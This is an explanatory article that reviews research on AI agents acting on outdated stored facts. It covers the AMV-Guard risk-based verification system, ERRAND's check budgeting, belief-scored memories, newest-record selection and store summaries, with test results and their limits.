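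Real checks can also be wrong. The table shows the expected costs if the check gives the right answer 95% of the time.

| Possible loss | Act at once | Check first | Leave it to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £0.05 | £2.05 | £10 |
| £2,000 | £100 | £7.95 | £10 |
| £20,000 | £1,000 | £12 | £10 |

The agent should decline the £20,000 payment without checking, because it would decline whatever the check showed. Even if the check confirmed the bank details, they would still have a 0.28% chance of being wrong, an expected loss of £55. With these figures, checking is the best choice for possible losses between about £62 and £2,820. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that as the possible loss rises, the best choice can move from acting to checking to declining, even though the note stays the same.

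### How AMV-Guard decides

The AMV-Guard system runs just before an agent takes an action with outside consequences. It uses a language model and a set of rules to list the facts the action depends on. Sending a text message, for example, requires the right phone number and a working mobile connection.

A statistical model then estimates the chance that each stored fact is wrong. Its inputs include the fact's age, how trustworthy its source is, how many records support or contradict it, and the language model's confidence in it. The system recalibrates this estimate against cases with known outcomes. For example, if 40% of the facts given a 20% chance of being wrong had turned out wrong, recalibration would raise such estimates towards 40%.

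AMV-Guard uses the estimates and the size of the possible loss to calculate the value of each available check. It runs the most valuable check, updates its estimates and repeats. When no single check is worth running, it evaluates pairs, since two checks together can justify an action that neither would justify alone. In a development test, evaluating pairs raised the share of safe actions it allowed from 17% to 100%.

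### What the tests found

The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated phone. An agent saved facts about the phone in one session. The researchers then secretly changed some of the phone's settings or contacts, and the agent proposed an action from memory. The 640 test cases included broken checks, checks that contradicted each other, and sources with misleading trust ratings.

| | Cases with a harmful action let through | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an approved action went ahead | Tasks completed |
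|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| EnvProbe | 49.0% | 2.02 | 87.0% | 74.5% |
| Fixed choice of checks | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

EnvProbe, an existing method that the researchers adapted, chooses checks by how critical, old and uncertain a fact looks. The method that checked everything still let harmful actions through because it did not account for the risk that remained after an unreliable check. The fixed method used the same estimates as AMV-Guard but did not revise its choice of checks after seeing a result. Like AMV-Guard, it let no harmful actions through, so the safety seems to come mainly from the estimates and the rule for acting on them. Choosing each check based on the last result cut the cost by a third.

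Task completion was a poor proxy for safety. The agent that always acted completed 68.2% of tasks, but 68.8% of its runs included a harmful action, so at least 37% of its runs counted as both completed and harmful. Comparing completion rates alone would have shown only a gap of about six points between this agent and AMV-Guard.

The zero in the table covers only the decisions AMV-Guard was responsible for. Across all runs, 7.0% still included a harmful action, for example because the agent had misunderstood the request. The hidden changes were also the same kinds as in the training cases. On AppWorld, with a simpler version of the system, harmful actions fell from 19.0% of cases without checks to 7.9%, but completed tasks also fell, from 35.5% to 28.0%. The fixed method did about as well there, with harmful actions at 8.4% and completed tasks at 30.5%. AppWorld had only 100 tasks, so the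 differences between the two methods could be due to chance.

### Wrong probabilities and wrong losses

AMV-Guard's decisions depend on well-calibrated estimates. When the researchers replaced its estimates with raw confidence, the calibration error rose from 0.082 to 0.319. The system then ran no checks and let harmful actions through in 65.8% of cases, almost as many as an agent that always acted. With estimates fitted on a tenth of the training data, it let harmful actions through in 3.4% of cases but also blocked 14% of safe actions. Rewards for accurately stated confidence, like those used to train search agents, might provide better starting estimates.

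The loss figures matter just as much. In another experiment, the researchers varied the size of the loss but kept the actions and notes the same. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. It let no harmful actions through at the high level, but it let them through in 64.2% of cases at the medium level, as often as a version that ignored the size of the loss. A firm that underestimated the cost of a misdirected parcel could lose most of the protection without noticing.

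### Spending a limited number of checks

Checks also compete with the agent's tasks for time, and *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) treats each check as an action. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model worked through 2,000 steps in a simulated world with 26 notes that were correct at the start. Without checks, it succeeded in 85.8% of the steps that relied on a note that was still true and 6.3% of those that relied on an outdated one.

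ERRAND prioritizes checking notes that are both doubtful and often used. If a note is almost certainly right, a check adds little, and if it is almost certainly wrong, the agent can stop using it without a check. When the agent passes a place that a note describes, it compares the note with the place without taking extra steps. With at most 12 checks per 100 steps, ERRAND succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with 61.9% for a method that checked eagerly and 51.1% for no checks. Without a limit, ERRAND used 11.0% of its steps for checks. The eager method used 70.7%, and its success rate was still 4.5 points lower than ERRAND's with the limit.

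Replacing ERRAND's calibrated estimates with uncalibrated ones also lowered success more than removing any other part, by 13.0 points. A schedule based on how long each kind of fact usually lasts did well at first, with 68.3% success, but fell to 46.7% when facts changed at different rates from those the schedule was based on. Even a correct date is a weak guide to whether a fact still holds if nobody knows how quickly that kind of fact changes.

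Agents that choose which memories to check may miss the one that is out of date. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), an agent had six notes and could choose two to check against their source records. One note prohibited a discount, but a later record had lifted the ban. Six Claude and GPT models opened that record in about a fifth of episodes. When the ban had been lifted, they followed the outdated note 77.3% of the time. When the experimenter replaced one of their two choices with that record, the models followed it in 145 of 150 episodes, compared with 34 when they made both choices themselves.

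Showing the date of the latest record beside every note did not measurably help. A one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on a possible action raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 16 to 150 out of 150. The instruction suited this test because the outdated note prohibited the action the agent was inclined to take. An outdated address does not prohibit anything, so the same instruction might lead a purchasing agent to check other notes instead of the address.

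### Keeping competing answers

A memory can also record uncertainty. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose requests to an online service keep timing out. An ordinary memory might record only that the service has failed, and the agent would then avoid it and never find out that it works again. The paper's system, BeliefMem, also records the possibility that the service was only limiting requests, and gives each explanation a score.

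New support raises an explanation's score from p to

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s),

where s is the strength of the new evidence, as judged by a language model. Scores cannot exceed 0.99. Evidence for a competing explanation cuts the score to 0.25. When the agent searches its memory, it sees the competing explanations and their scores.

In the household game ALFWorld, an agent with BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best of six other memory systems. When it kept only the most likely conclusion, it completed 28.7%. With all the alternatives but not their scores, it completed 51.8%, so most of the gain in this game came from keeping the alternatives. On LoCoMo, these scores mattered more. BeliefMem also corrected planted errors nearly twice as often as a memory that stored one conclusion.

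The formula treats every piece of evidence as independent, so repeated copies of the same claim raise its score. Suppose the email from Harlow in March gives Dock Road a score of 0.7, and each shipping record counts as further evidence of strength 0.7. The score is 0.91 after one shipment and 0.97 after two, though both records only repeat the email. In September, Harlow's new email lowers Dock Road to 0.25 and adds Mill Lane at 0.7 or more. If the agent then files one more record that mentions Dock Road, Dock Road rises to 0.78 and Mill Lane falls to 0.25. The agent would still see both addresses, but with the wrong one ranked first.

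AMV-Guard could make a similar mistake because it uses the number of supporting records as an input. Its training cases, but not its test cases, included facts that changed together. Source labels would let either system trace each record to its original source and count all copies as one.

Liao and colleagues state that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. Every new conclusion starts with a score of at least 0.7, however weak the evidence. Multiplying such a score by the size of a payment would not give a meaningful expected loss, so the scores would need recalibration before a system like AMV-Guard could use them.

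### Letting code choose the newest record

Picking the newest record needs no probabilities and takes almost no computation. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram tested their combination of a language model and ordinary code on lists of numbered facts, where a higher number meant a newer version. On the longest lists, GPT-4o-mini got 61% of questions right when it answered directly from ten retrieved facts. Accuracy rose to 82% when the model extracted the facts that matched the question and code chose the newest. The same method with GPT-4o reached 93%.

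The gain on these lists came from separating the two steps, since GPT-4o-mini also reached 82% when it made the final choice itself. In a rough review of about 30 errors, half involved confusion about the subject of a fact or the relation it described. Using code for the final choice can't correct these errors, because they happen earlier.

On 45 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, the method got 26 right, compared with 29 for answering directly, a difference that could be due to chance. One question it missed was about the status before the current one, which a rule that picks the newest fact can't return.

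The numbers in the main test were always correct. False dates could mislead both AMV-Guard and a rule in code. Age is one of AMV-Guard's inputs, so a date that is falsely recent could lower its risk estimate and make it less likely to run the check that would reveal the problem. None of its test cases included a false date.

### What a store has to record

Choosing the newest record also fails when a plan is cancelled and not replaced. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) asked what a store must record so that an agent can recognise, before searching, that the store holds something the agent shouldn't use. In one case, a user has cancelled a trip to the Brazilian carnival but asks what to expect on the upcoming trip. Retrieving only the newest record for each attribute found none of the 26 records that mattered in such cases.

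The researchers gave models a summary of the store that left out its contents but listed the numbers of active, replaced, cancelled and expired records, along with attribute names such as "trip_plan". They then asked the same question about two versions of the store, one where the old record was still valid and one where it was no longer usable. The table shows how often a model gave the version with the unusable record a higher probability of containing a record it shouldn't use. Ties count as half, and guessing would give 50%.

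| Attributes the summary named | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Name lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced facts only | 73% | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Replaced, cancelled and expired facts | 90% | 91% | 94% | 91% |

The name lookup only compares the question with the listed names by vector similarity, yet it did about as well as the smaller models. So what was recorded in the store mattered more than which of these methods used it.

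Existing stores recorded this information poorly. FR-Bank, the researchers' earlier system, marked 5,968 entries as stale when only about 102 were. Mem0 overwrote old values in the records it returned. On a larger set of questions, using FR-Bank's labels instead of correct ones lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 0.73 to 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5. Mullick and Tüzün tested only whether models could judge the store, so better records might not lead to better answers.

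Even a current, relevant record can be unsuitable. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a record admissible if the agent may use it for a particular person, purpose and time. For example, one person's note about shopping at a market is inadmissible for answering a question about what someone else bought there. If the information needed to decide is missing, the paper classifies the record as unresolved instead of safe.

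Restricting searches to the right person's records raised the share of required records among the top 20 from 43.2% to 53.3%. Once 20% of the records' labels were missing or swapped, restricted search no longer reliably matched or beat unrestricted search. Models that judged admissibility from the text alone did badly. When limited to wrongly rejecting at most 1% of the required records, GPT-5.6 Sol caught none of the inadmissible ones.

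### Facts that nobody can look up

Some facts can't be checked against a live source. A supplier may not answer, and only the user knows whether they still like spicy food. When AMV-Guard can't check a stored fact, it acts if the estimated risk is low enough and otherwise declines. It could still suggest a restaurant, but would leave a large payment to a person. CUPMEM marks such facts as unknown, and BeliefMem keeps the alternatives available, but neither approach determines which one is true.

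The agent's memory may be the only source for questions about the past. Harlow can confirm its current address but may have no record of which address the agent used in July. If the memory overwrites old values, as Mem0's did, the agent then has nowhere to look up the July address.

Facts that can't be checked are also the hardest to assign a probability to. AMV-Guard learned its estimates from a simulator that showed which notes were wrong. A firm could learn similar estimates for addresses by recording which parcels were returned. For facts it can never check, it would have to base its estimate on other kinds of fact, and it couldn't tell whether a figure such as "5%" was right.
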